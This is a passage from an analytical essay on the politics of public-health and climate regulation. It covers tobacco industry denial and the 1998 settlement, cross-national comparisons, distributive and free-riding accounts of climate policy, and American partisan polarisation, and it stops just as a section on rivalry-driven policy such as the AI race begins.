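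The main manufacturers began making the first argument in January 1954, when they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They disputed the evidence on cancer and promised to pay for research. Much of this research dealt with other possible causes of disease, and the companies' publicists put journalists in touch with scientists who doubted the link. The Tobacco Institute, which the industry founded in 1958, sought recognition as the main source of authoritative information about the business. A 1969 internal memo from the company Brown & Williamson summarized the strategy as "Doubt is our product." As long as the science seemed unsettled, legislators had a reason to wait and smokers had a reason to put off quitting, so the companies did not need to win the scientific argument.

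They used the same method on second-hand smoke. Nathanson cites Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero's analysis of 106 review articles on the subject. An author's ties to the tobacco industry were the only characteristic that predicted whether a review would find passive smoking harmless.

The argument from choice lasted longer, and Klein (2010) notes that food and drink companies have taken it up in the debate about obesity. It works partly because many people dislike being told how to live. Wiley, Berman and Blanke observe in *Who's Your Nanny* that complaints about paternalism have political influence and also appear in lawsuits against existing health laws.

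The two arguments conflicted after 1964. Kersh and Morone recount that the industry's public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, proposed mailing the Surgeon General's report to every citizen, so that anyone who smoked after that could be said to have accepted the risk. The executives vehemently refused, since the mailing would have advertised the case against their own product. They could then hardly argue credibly that smokers had understood a danger which the companies themselves denied. American juries tolerated the contradiction for a long time, and no smoker collected damages from a cigarette company until 2001.

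Snowdon (2025) disputes that the industry's conduct was so unusual, arguing in *The Playbook* that health campaigners use nearly all the tactics that critics attribute to a "tobacco playbook". The report comes from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that has taken money from tobacco companies. His argument is fair for ordinary politics, because both sides lobby, commission research and build coalitions. But Snowdon allows some narrow exceptions, and denying a lethal danger that a company's own scientists have confirmed seems an obvious candidate.

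### The bystander's risk

In January 1971 the Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, called for a ban on smoking in "all confined public places". Within weeks a few people in Maryland founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP), and similar groups followed elsewhere. The first issue of GASP's newsletter described non-smokers as involuntary victims whose right to clean air outweighed the smoker's right to a harmful habit. Nathanson regards this as a radical change in who bore the risk and the responsibility. Americans who disliked government interference could now support restrictions on smoking, because even strict libertarians accept that the state may stop one person from harming another.

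Laws followed quickly in some places. Arizona restricted smoking in certain public places in 1973, and Madison, Wisconsin, restricted it in restaurants in 1976. By 1993 more than 500 local governments had some kind of smoking rule, and nearly all of these rules were adopted after 1980. By 1995 all but ten states limited smoking in state government offices, and all but twenty limited it in restaurants.

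The new frame clearly came before these laws and before most of the science. The first large studies linking a spouse's smoke to lung cancer appeared in 1981, and the Surgeon General's first full report on involuntary smoking followed in 1986. Nathanson dates the bystander's entry into the debate to the early 1970s, and the industry's own papers support her, though some historians date it to the 1986 report. In 1973 a tobacco industry source warned that the feeling that smoking was "somehow socially unacceptable" threatened the business more than advertising bans did. A poll the Tobacco Institute commissioned in 1978 led to the same conclusion. Campaigners did not need strong evidence on second-hand smoke because people already knew that cigarettes killed smokers and tolerate far less risk from others than from themselves.

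The 1986 report still had an effect. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights from 1990, and the report gave cities and employers an official reason to restrict smoking further. By then much of the public had already been persuaded. The share of Americans who thought smoking endangered non-smokers had risen from 46% in 1974 to 81% in 1987. Support for strict rules was much lower. In surveys up to 1987, no more than 23% wanted to ban smoking in restaurants.

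At this stage, the blame fell on smokers, and manufacturers barely figured. GASP's founders wanted to make smoking so unpopular that smokers would give up, and the rules restricted where people could smoke. This fits Kersh and Morone's account, in which a "demon user" is one of the triggers for government action, but not the view that governments act firmly only after the public turns on the producer.

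### The industry's deceit

The American Cancer Society dropped its truce with the tobacco companies in the 1980s. In April 1988 one of its officials said on national television that "tobacco companies are merchants of death". His explanation of the change, which Nathanson found in the society's files, suggests that regulation made this attack on the industry possible. Congress had banned broadcast advertising and strengthened the packet warnings, more of its members were speaking out, and the society "began to see" that it could safely criticise manufacturers.

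Addiction had a similar history. Doctors had known for years that nicotine was addictive, but the Surgeon General did not devote a report to it until 1988. The finding hurt the industry most once people learned that the companies had known too. In April 1994 seven chief executives swore before a House subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were printing leaked Brown & Williamson papers in which company lawyers and scientists had said thirty years earlier that it was.

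That May, Mississippi's attorney general sued the industry to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies could not argue that the state, like a smoker, had accepted the risk, so the suit made taxpayers another group of bystanders. According to Kersh and Morone, 31 other states sued within three years. They add that party politics helped, because although Republicans controlled Congress and most governorships, Democrats held the attorney general's office in 30 states and could go to court without waiting for a legislature.

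The attorneys general and the companies first negotiated a national deal that needed an act of Congress, but the Senate killed the bill in June 1998. In November, 46 states settled directly with the largest manufacturers, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Separate deals with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota bring the total to the $246 billion that Kersh and Morone cite. The companies also stopped using billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise, closed the Tobacco Institute and made millions of internal documents public.

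| Years | Who took most of the blame | Main changes in American law | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1970 | Smokers, for choosing the risk | Packet warnings; ban on broadcast advertising | 42% in 1965, 37% in 1970 |
| 1971–1987 | Smokers, for harming others | State and local limits on where people smoke | 37% in 1974, 29% in 1987 |
| 1988–1997 | Smokers and, increasingly, companies | Smoke-free flights; wider limits in workplaces and restaurants | 28% in 1988, 25% in 1997 |
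| 1998–2005 | Companies, for deceit | The settlement; higher state taxes; smoke-free bars in some states | 24% in 1998, 21% in 2005 |

Most of the fall in smoking up to 2005 therefore came before the industry's disgrace. Kersh and Morone report only a slight decline after the settlement, and little or no change among young people between 2002 and 2004. They somewhat understate the decline. Adult smoking, which had almost stopped falling in the 1990s, began to fall again and reached about 12% in 2022. Smoking among high school students fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003.

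Blame was only part of the reason smoking fell. The tobacco companies raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by 45 cents as soon as they settled, and many states then increased their taxes. Higher prices deter teenagers in particular, because they have little money.

It is also doubtful that the government became tough on the industry. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate nicotine as a drug in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority. The settlement did not restrict how the states used the money, and most spent little of it on reducing smoking. Because the annual payments vary with cigarette sales, the states also gained an interest in the industry's survival. This pattern fits Schneider and Ingram's description of "contenders", groups on whom officials impose burdens that look heavier than they are.

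### Denmark, Britain, France and Canada

Danes had access to the same research as Americans, but Danish politicians long showed little interest in it. *Making tobacco consumption a political issue in the United States and Denmark* (Albæk, Green-Pedersen and Nielsen, 2007) compares issue expansion in the two countries, the process by which a question spreads from specialists to the wider political system. American campaigners who failed in Congress could try a regulator, a state, a city council or a court. Danish campaigners had fewer places to raise the issue because Denmark is a small unitary country where parliament settles most such questions.

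*Fra individuelt valg til samfundsproblem* ("From individual choice to societal problem"), a review of 175 publications, found that until the 2000s Danish tobacco policy consisted mostly of informing the public, on the assumption that staying smoke-free was each citizen's responsibility. Swedish officials were discussing society's responsibility for a non-smoking population as early as the 1950s. The comparison is useful because both countries are rich and have strong welfare states and public health care. Danes' belief in personal responsibility appears to have gone together with light regulation, much as the blame theory would predict.

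Denmark's tobacco policy stayed weak for a long time. According to the Global Tobacco Index, which campaigners use to track the industry's influence on governments, tobacco prices rose less in Denmark between 1998 and 2019 than anywhere else in Europe. Smoking rose from 21.1% in 2016 to 23.1% in 2017, according to a BMJ blog, while the government announced ambitious goals but passed no new law. Tobacco taxes became an issue in the 2019 election, and the new Social Democratic government and most other parties agreed to a large price increase, plain packaging and a ban on displaying cigarettes in shops. By 2021 Denmark was one of the two most improved countries in a European ranking of tobacco policy.

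*Tobacco control in Denmark* identifies seven influences that changed Danish politicians' minds, including national data, a broad alliance of organisations, constant media coverage and a strict focus on children and young people. Anger at the industry is not among them, though some members of the alliance may well have felt it. The Danish case suggests that concern for innocent victims can be enough to move politicians, even when they don't blame the industry. Danes also didn't need strict laws to smoke less over the longer run. Haarløv and Scavenius, in *The Delegitimisation of Smoking in Denmark and the US*, count both countries as successes because daily smoking has fallen greatly in each over the past 70 years.

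Nathanson widened her comparison in *Collective Actors and Corporate Targets in Tobacco Control* (2005), which examines whom people in the United States, Canada, Britain and France blamed for the dangers of smoking, and how grassroots campaigners responded. She found that activists in Canada, Britain and France targeted the industry and the state earlier than Americans did, while local campaigns about passive smoking mattered much more in the United States.

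These differences show in the laws each country passed. France restricted tobacco advertising in 1976 and banned nearly all of it in 1991. Canada passed a broad advertising ban in 1988, but the courts struck down much of it in 1995. In 2001 Canada became the first country to put large photographs of diseased organs on packets. American governments did less to restrain companies, partly because the constitution protects commercial speech, but many American cities had smoke-free restaurants years before Paris or London. Britain fits this pattern less well, because its activists criticised the industry from the early 1970s, yet ministers relied on voluntary agreements with manufacturers until Parliament banned most advertising in 2002.

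Blaming the industry early did not guarantee less smoking. In the mid-2010s, nearly three in ten French adults still smoked every day, more than twice the American share. Blame on the industry seems to predict whom the rules will bind better than it predicts how soon they come or how well they work.

### Denormalising the industry

Denormalisation is a campaign to make a product, its use or its maker socially unacceptable. GASP tried to denormalise smoking. In 1990 California targeted the manufacturers, with television advertisements that showed executives cynically looking for new smokers to replace those who had died. A cigarette tax that voters had approved two years earlier paid for the advertisements. The American "truth" campaign, funded by the 1998 settlement, extended this approach nationwide in 2000. It told teenagers that the companies were manipulating them, so that refusing a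 cigarette became the rebellious choice. The companies had anticipated such attacks, and the settlement barred the foundation behind the campaign from "vilification" of them. One company took the foundation to court over this restriction and lost.

The main review of such campaigns, published by Ruth Malone, Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero in 2012, covered 60 studies. Most indicated that attacking the industry reduced smoking, kept some people from starting and made more smokers intend to quit. People who had seen more of the message tended to respond more. Results for some other outcomes were mixed. In one of the better-known studies, published in 2005, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas where young people had seen more or less of the "truth" advertising. They attributed about 22% of the drop in student smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign.

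These findings show that people who distrust cigarette companies are less likely to smoke, but not that legislatures are more likely to regulate those companies when voters distrust them. Malone and her co-authors thought that denormalisation might also build political support for stronger measures, but the studies they reviewed mostly measured smoking and attitudes.

Shaming tobacco companies has an advantage over shaming smokers. Smokers who feel despised may hide their smoking from their doctors, and the shame of smoking falls increasingly on people who are already poor.

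### Keeping the industry out of policy

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that came into force in 2005, reflects distrust of the industry. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Leaked and subpoenaed papers helped bring this about. In 2000, a committee of experts used them to show that cigarette companies had secretly tried for years to weaken the WHO's work on tobacco.

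The article is a single sentence, so the parties adopted guidelines for applying it in 2008. They rest on the premise that the interests of the industry and of public health cannot be reconciled. Under the guidelines, officials should meet the companies only when regulation requires it, and in the open. They should refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and gifts, declare conflicts of interest, and treat corporate charity as marketing. The rules are also meant to cover state-owned tobacco companies. The guidelines are not binding. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

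Studlar and Cairney, in *Multilevel Governance, Public Health and the Regulation of Food*, report that the WHO and many governments shut the tobacco industry out of policymaking, which shifted power towards health groups. Few other legal industries are treated this way. Practice varies a good deal between governments. Denmark is a party to the convention, but a 2018 examination of its policies by the WHO's European office found that the industry was lobbying actively and that the public could see only a small part of what it did. Lee, Eckhardt and Holden (2016), in *Tobacco industry globalization and global health governance*, report that the industry has kept expanding across borders despite the convention.

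### How much does blame explain?

Nearly half a century passed between the studies of 1950 and the settlement of 1998. Supporters of the blame theory can reply that they would expect this delay, because knowing that cigarettes kill is different from believing that a company is at fault. This reply works for the 1998 settlement but less well for the laws of the 1970s and 1980s, which came while the companies' reputation was still largely intact. Nathanson's argument fits these laws better than accounts that stress the demon industry, because it also gives weight to innocent victims, organisation and political openings.

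Many of the measures that followed also fell on smokers. Smoking bans restrict them directly, and they pay most of the cost of tobacco taxes and the 1998 settlement. A defender of this view could answer that a tax is meant to reduce sales, no matter who pays it, and that companies would not have fought tax increases so hard if the increases had cost them nothing. That is true, but one might expect a public that blamed only the manufacturers to take the money from their profits.

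Smoking had meanwhile become a habit of the less privileged. Nathanson shows that in 1994 Americans who had not finished high school smoked at about the same rate as highly educated Americans had in 1966. The early campaigners for non-smokers' rights came largely from affluent communities, often university towns, and had much less success with manual workers. A representative of the main trade union federation pointed out in the 1990s that many of its members still smoked and thought they should be allowed to at work and in bars. Legislators may therefore have become stricter because the voters they listened to most had given up cigarettes.

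The timing does not rule this out. Educated Americans were already quitting faster than others when the first local rules appeared in the 1970s, so who smoked and who was blamed changed at the same time. Each change probably reinforced the other, since people find it easier to condemn a habit their friends have dropped.

Obesity offers a rough test of the theory. Critics have accused food companies of manipulating children, and lawyers have sued them, much as they did cigarette companies. In *The Politics of Obesity*, Kersh found two competing frames, personal responsibility and people's surroundings, and little federal action. By early 2005, fourteen states had passed laws to protect food companies from obesity lawsuits. Food companies had been more careful than the tobacco industry. Kersh and Morone describe how the companies accepted that obesity was a problem, sponsored sport and sold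 "lite" products. They were also easier to defend, because everyone has to eat and, as Studlar and Cairney note, it is hard to claim that no amount of food is safe. Accusing an industry may achieve little unless it has been caught lying about a product that people don't need.

Studlar and Cairney accept that framing matters but treat it as one of three conditions for government action. Health officials must also take over the issue from departments that promote trade and farming, and politicians need a moment when they have both the motive and the chance to act. In their account, the public seldom demanded tobacco laws but usually came to like them once they were in place. They also stress that tobacco was losing its economic importance as smoking declined. Bayer and Feldman (2012) point out in *Tobacco Control in Industrialized Nations* that much of the early resistance came from both public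 bodies and private firms that depended on tobacco revenue.

Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009, eleven years after the settlement. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the bill, but its smaller rivals opposed it and complained that new limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead.

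## The view that organised interests decide, whatever the framing: climate policy

Philip Morris and its rivals disagreed about the 2009 tobacco law because it would affect their sales differently, although the public blamed all of them. Many political scientists who study climate policy think interests like these explain most of what governments do. They first ask who would lose money or work under a proposed law and how well those people are organised. On their view, frames and group loyalties mostly follow from these stakes. A coal company pays for advertisements about jobs because it owns coal, and people in a mining town resent carbon taxes as an attack on their way of life because the mine pays their wages. If so, a new way of talking about climate change should change policy little unless somebody's stakes change too.

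### Polluters on both sides of politics

The political scientist Matto Mildenberger, in *Carbon Captured* (2020), calls the polluters' main advantage "double representation". Carbon-intensive companies work through business associations, which object to the cost of climate policy and have influence in parties on the right. Workers in the same industries fear for their jobs and belong to unions with influence in parties on the left. Polluters therefore have allies in government whichever side is in power.

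Climate change also divides unions and businesses among themselves. A teachers' union has little reason to oppose a carbon tax that miners fear, and a software company can afford one that would ruin a cement maker. Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) describes the resulting coalitions as too weak and diffuse to pass laws.

Several examples come from the United States. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, and David Boren, a Democratic senator from the oil state of Oklahoma, helped defeat it. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that put no limits on developing countries. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored the resolution, and the coal miners' union supported it. When the House narrowly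 passed its cap-and-trade bill in 2009, 44 Democrats voted against it.

*Who Governs Climate Change?* matched the votes on the 2009 bill with data on individual business sites. Representatives were less likely to support the bill if their districts had more carbon-intensive firms, and more likely if they had more clean-technology firms. To test whether the firms influenced the votes, the study used the fracking boom, which changed local industry for reasons that had little to do with local politics. The pattern held, but it was stronger among conservatives and weaker where the public had mobilised, so business alone did not decide the votes.

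Polluters are powerful in many countries, and Mildenberger explains the differences in those countries' climate policies by how polluters gain access to lawmakers. In Norway, governments routinely bargain with employers and unions. Polluters there could accept an early policy because they could shape it, and the carbon tax of 1991 exempted much of heavy industry. In the United States and Australia, polluters' access depends more on who holds office, so they have more reason to fight climate policy. As a result, policy tends to come late, and the next government may undo it. Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and its conservative successor repealed it two years later.

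### Owners with everything to lose

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) extends the argument from industries to everything people own or earn a living from, including skills. It argues that holders of "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, lose if governments cut emissions, while holders of "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as beach houses and fisheries, lose if governments don't. Many people and firms hold some of each, and their interest in climate policy depends on the balance between the two and how easily they could switch. A bank can sell its oil shares quickly, but a 50-year-old miner may never find another job that pays as well.

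Colgan and colleagues use the term "existential politics" for disputes in which people could lose something of central importance to them, whereas most economic disputes are about somewhat higher or lower wages and prices. They ask whether the world should have Miami Beach and the Marshall Islands or coal miners and ExxonMobil. People facing such a loss will fight a policy even if it benefits the country as a whole.

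In this theory, the contest also changes over time, because owners' political power depends on what their assets are worth. A law that makes coal plants less valuable leaves their owners with less money for lobbying and gives politicians less reason to protect them, so the next law is easier to pass. Delay has the opposite effect, because it keeps polluters rich while storms and floods reduce the value of the other side's property.

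Compensation may break the deadlock. Colgan and colleagues point out that Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and a civil war followed. Germany also offered compensation when it decided to phase out coal power. Its 2020 law allowed coal plants to run until 2038 at the latest, and the government promised their owners more than €4 billion and the mining regions up to €40 billion.

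Owners of vulnerable property have pushed for climate policy much less than the theory would suggest. American coastal real estate is worth far more than American coal mines, yet its owners have seldom campaigned for carbon taxes. One likely reason is that emissions from anywhere in the world raise sea levels in Florida, so a Floridian gains only a little from American cuts. This is a free-rider explanation, the kind that theories based on organised interests were meant to replace.

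### Free-riding and distributive conflict

For decades, scholars of international relations treated climate change as a free-riding problem. Every country benefits from lower emissions anywhere but pays the full cost of its own cuts, so each prefers to let the others act. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Mildenberger argued that the main conflict is instead a domestic one over who pays. As Kennard and Schnakenberg summarize their case in *Comment* (2023), free-riding theory implies that countries match each other's policies and do nothing unless a formal agreement restrains free-riders. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed what governments had done and found neither pattern.

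Kennard and Schnakenberg replied that standard free-riding models imply neither of these things. Suppose, for example, that there are five identical countries, and a ton of carbon cut anywhere spares each of them $20 of damage. In each country, the first ton costs almost nothing to cut, and the cost per ton rises by $1 with every further million tons cut. A country that counts only its own savings will cut 20 million tons, because the next ton would cost more than the $20 it saves that country. But that ton would save the five countries $100 in total, so they would all be better off if each cut 100 million. Each country is therefore free-riding, even though it cuts some emissions without a treaty.

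If one country stops cutting emissions, the other four still save $20 at home for each ton they cut, so each continues to cut 20 million tons. If warming does more harm the further it goes, each ton becomes more valuable to cut, and they will cut slightly more. Countries retaliate only if they have made their own efforts conditional on everyone else's.

| Account | Main obstacle to climate policy | What other countries do when one defects | Remedy |
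|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding with reciprocity | Each country fears paying while others don't | Cut less | A treaty with monitoring and penalties |
| Free-riding without reciprocity | Each country counts only its own benefits | Carry on with their modest cuts, or cut slightly more | A treaty that commits all of them to more |
| Distributive conflict | Domestic groups that would lose money or jobs | Carry on, unless the defection helps opponents at home | Compensation for the losers and growth in clean industries |

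The objection is logically correct. When governments keep their climate policies after another country defects, this is evidence against theories of reciprocity, but it cannot show whether distributive conflict or ordinary free-riding explains their behaviour. However, the free-riding model fits almost any reaction, so the reactions that occur give it little support. Aklin and Mildenberger emphasise the lack of positive evidence in the title of their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

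Colgan and colleagues suggest looking at behaviour that free-riding cannot explain. A free-rider benefits when others cut their emissions. But Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C target, because cuts anywhere reduce demand for its oil. The same reasoning applies to the five largest private oil companies, which were spending more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

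When some countries have rejected or left climate agreements, others have mostly continued to act. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but the European Union ratified it the next year and opened a carbon market in 2005. Canada is a partial exception. It left Kyoto in 2011 and complained that the treaty did not bind the United States or China. This sounds like reciprocity, but the Canadian government also strongly supported the Alberta oil industry.

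The latest test began in January 2025, when President Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement for the second time. A year later his administration moved to leave the United Nations climate convention, which no country had done before, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Global Fallout From America's Climate Retreat* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that Congress ended most clean-energy tax credits early in July 2025, and that by May 2026 the administration had quickly reversed many older policies. The European Union did not follow. It joined China in July 2025 in promising stronger targets, according to ScheerPost's *US Government May Be Abandoning the Global Climate Fight* (2025), and at the end of that year it settled on a 90% cut from 1990 levels by 2040. But it let governments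 meet part of the target with foreign carbon credits and postponed a carbon price on heating and road fuel until 2028. In January 2026 it also began to apply a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement. Europe softened its policy mainly under pressure from manufacturers and from households worried about fuel bills. This fits the distributive account, although manufacturers complained most about competition from countries without a carbon price.

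*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* calculated that other countries had together promised between 2.5 and 10.8 times as much in emissions cuts as the United States, and took this as a sign that American pledges prompt others. The ratio does not show what those countries would have promised if the United States had offered nothing.

The two accounts are also compatible. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, attributes nations' failure to cooperate partly to fossil-fuel producers, who bear concentrated costs from climate policy and either lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers.

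### Do voters insist that others act first?

American politicians have often said that voters will not accept sacrifices while China and India go on polluting. Tingley and Tomz (2013) tested this claim in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, using surveys from 26 countries. In a 2009 poll in the United States and twelve European countries, 79% of people wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if others did less. The share ranged from 61% in Turkey to 92% in Portugal. In a World Bank poll in 16 countries before the Copenhagen summit, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement there, and 8% wanted it to act only if they did.

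Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans recruited online what the United States should do in five situations, from a large rise in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large fall. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and over 70 if they made large ones. If other countries burned more, the average stayed near 53. Democrats outnumbered Republicans two to one in the sample, but members of both parties showed the same pattern. Many Americans were willing to penalise polluting countries in other ways, such as sanctions or public shaming, especially if those countries had broken a treaty.

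Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer got similar results in the United States and India in 2015. Inside Science reports that most people in both countries would support action by their own government alone as much as an international agreement. In *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?*, Bernauer, Dong and colleagues (2016) asked the same question in China, using 1,067 people recruited through social media. In one experiment, participants read that experts considered a pledge by the United States, the European Union or India either fair or unfair. Even reading that a pledge was unfair did not reduce support for Chinese climate policy.

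Their other experiment tested framing more directly. Participants read one of eight arguments before saying whether China should cut emissions regardless of what other countries did. Some gave reasons for cuts, such as cleaner city air or new jobs, and others warned of high costs or lost exports. None had a statistically significant effect, and between half and two-thirds of participants supported unilateral cuts whichever argument they read. About 90% were attending or had attended university, and many probably favoured climate policy already, so the arguments for cuts had little room to increase support. The result suggests that a sentence or two of framing has little effect, but it isn't evidence about the effect of years of campaigning.

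*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) provides the best evidence that voters do care what other countries do. It surveyed 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Approval was 53% if only their own country introduced the tax and 59% if other major economies did too. The difference almost vanished among people who had read that the tax would prevent little of the climate damage, so joint action seems to appeal partly because it might work.

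In a companion experiment that included Americans, participants chose between climate policy packages. Raising the monthly cost to households from the lowest level to the highest (from about $53 to $213 in the American version) reduced support by 17 percentage points. Higher costs in other countries had about a third of that effect. Tingley and Tomz had found that people who expected higher energy prices were just as willing to act alone, but a general expectation of higher prices is easier to accept than a monthly bill.

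These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since most indicate that action abroad can raise support at home and that inaction abroad does limited harm to it. In *Domestic provision of global public goods*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022) found this pattern in China and the United States, though some people wanted to respond in kind to rising emissions, depending on which country was responsible and on their own country's record. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten countries and found that only unconditional foreign pledges raised support for ambitious policy.

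Voters, then, are not waiting for other countries to act, and about six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that countries would not do enough. Large majorities have supported action for years while policy has stayed weak. This is easier to explain if organised interests decide policy than if governments follow public perceptions of a risk, although some of the support would disappear once people had to pay for the policies.

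### ExxonMobil's language

Companies pay to frame issues, which suggests that framing makes a difference. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, historians of science then at Harvard, examined what the oil company ExxonMobil said about climate change from 1977 to 2014. Their 2017 study found that about four-fifths of the company's scientific papers and internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of its paid opinion articles in the *New York Times* did so, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil disputed the study, and Supran and Oreskes defended it in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020).

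Their next study, in 2021, examined how the company assigned responsibility. They used software to find words that were unusually common in one type of document compared with another. In its public articles, ExxonMobil wrote disproportionately about consumers, energy demand and efficiency, which presented warming as the result of people's demand for energy rather than of the fuel it sold them. It also tended to call climate change a "risk", which acknowledged the issue without saying that harm was under way. Supran and Oreskes compared this with how the tobacco industry presented smoking as the smoker's choice.

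Oil companies have a better case than cigarette makers for sharing the blame with their customers, since nearly everyone uses their product and many people could use less. But a household cannot rebuild the power grid or choose which fuels a country extracts. The study fits the idea that organised interests produce the framing, because the company's language shifted responsibility in a way that suited its business. The study did not measure whether that language changed readers' minds.

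### How climate became a party issue in the United States

In 1990 the Republican president George H. W. Bush signed a major clean-air law that large majorities of both parties in Congress had supported. Around that time, more than 70% of Republicans and of Democrats wanted the government to spend more on the environment. In 1997 about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. This movement of opinion into opposing camps that match the parties is called partisan polarisation.

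Other countries with oil, coal and conservative parties have mostly seen less of it. Only a handful of British MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. In a 2018 study of 25 countries, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that the link between conservative views and climate scepticism was strongest and most consistent in the United States and weak in most other countries. These differences can change. In 2025 the British Conservatives promised to repeal the 2008 act.

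Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the American partisan split over environmentalism could have been avoided. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, he compares the issue with other political issues, other countries and earlier decades, and argues that nothing about environmentalism makes it inherently left-wing. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his series, attributes the split mainly to individuals' choices. In the 1980s and early 1990s, climate scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democrats such as Al Gore and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Fossil-fuel companies allied with Republicans instead. The environmentalists then backed flawed measures, including the 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol, and the defeats gave opponents something to rally against. Heninger blames the companies and conservative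 think tanks more than the environmentalists, but he is most interested in what a movement can control.

Other researchers think industry money mattered more. The sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent lobbying Congress on climate between 2000 and 2016, and found that fossil-fuel, transport and utility interests outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. The money especially helps to explain what happened after 2008. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate that year, campaigned for a cap on emissions. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, then persuaded hundreds of politicians to sign a pledge against climate taxes. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who favoured a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010. Better relations between environmentalists and Republicans might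 not have survived that pressure.

A third explanation is that voters adopt the positions of party leaders. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians featured more prominently than Republican sceptics. Republican voters seem to have turned against climate policy partly because they kept hearing Democrats support it. This helps Heninger's case, since more Republicans supporting climate policy in the news might have weakened its association with Democrats.

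An explanation closer to Mildenberger's is that the parties now win their votes in different places. West Virginia voted for Clinton in 1996 and has voted Republican in every presidential election since. As coal and oil regions moved to the right, polluters lost much of their influence among Democrats and gained more among Republicans. In 2022 the Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without any Republican votes. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, one of their last senators from a coal state, had already forced them to drop a plan to penalise utilities that were slow to adopt clean power. Coal was not the only reason his state changed sides, but the shift shows how double representation can weaken and leave a conflict between parties.

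### Do interests explain enough?

Norway is a difficult case for a simple theory of interests. It produces far more oil and gas per person than the United States, yet in 1991 it introduced a carbon tax that covered its offshore producers. This was easier because nearly all its electricity came from hydropower, so the tax hardly affected power bills, and because it could go on exporting oil for other countries to burn. Australia, another large exporter, relied on coal at home, and its politicians fought over carbon pricing for more than a decade. Interests explain much of this contrast if they include how a country uses energy as well as how much it sells. But they don't fully explain the timing, which Mildenberger attributes partly to political institutions.

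Party identity now appears to influence support for climate policy in its own right. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans just before Trump's second inauguration and again after he left the Paris Agreement. They report in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) that Republican support for the agreement fell by 9.3 percentage points. Nobody's job or investments had changed much in those few weeks, so Republicans were most likely following their leader. Their beliefs about climate change barely moved. In a University of Chicago survey, *Americans’ Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change*, 69% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans considered climate policy very important.

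Congress is a harder test, because its members hear directly from local employers. Most of the factory investment that followed the 2022 law went to districts with Republican representatives. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of its tax credits, because companies had already begun to build. The next July, nearly all of those still in the House voted for the law that cut most of the credits short. That law was a single package that included tax cuts their party badly wanted, and oil and gas producers gained from it, so interests still played a part. It also treated nuclear power and carbon capture, which had powerful Republican supporters, more favourably than wind and solar, which Trump had attacked for years.

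## The view that a rival nation makes governments act: from Sputnik to the AI race

The climate law of August 2022 passed without any Republican votes. That summer, 17 Republican senators and 24 Republican representatives helped the Democrats pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. Both laws paid companies to build factories in the United States, but supporters of the CHIPS Act could argue that the country needed the factories to compete with China. People who hold the fourth view think this is typical, and that a government deadlocked by parties and lobbies will act once a rival nation threatens to pull ahead.

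The comparison is not entirely fair. Chip companies wanted the CHIPS money, and few groups stood to lose from it. Democrats paid for the climate law partly by taxing large companies, and oil and coal producers expected it to reduce their sales. Because spending against a rival usually creates winners at home and rules that restrain an industry create losers, a foreign threat might lead governments to subsidize industries much more readily than to restrain them.

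### What a threat can do for a government

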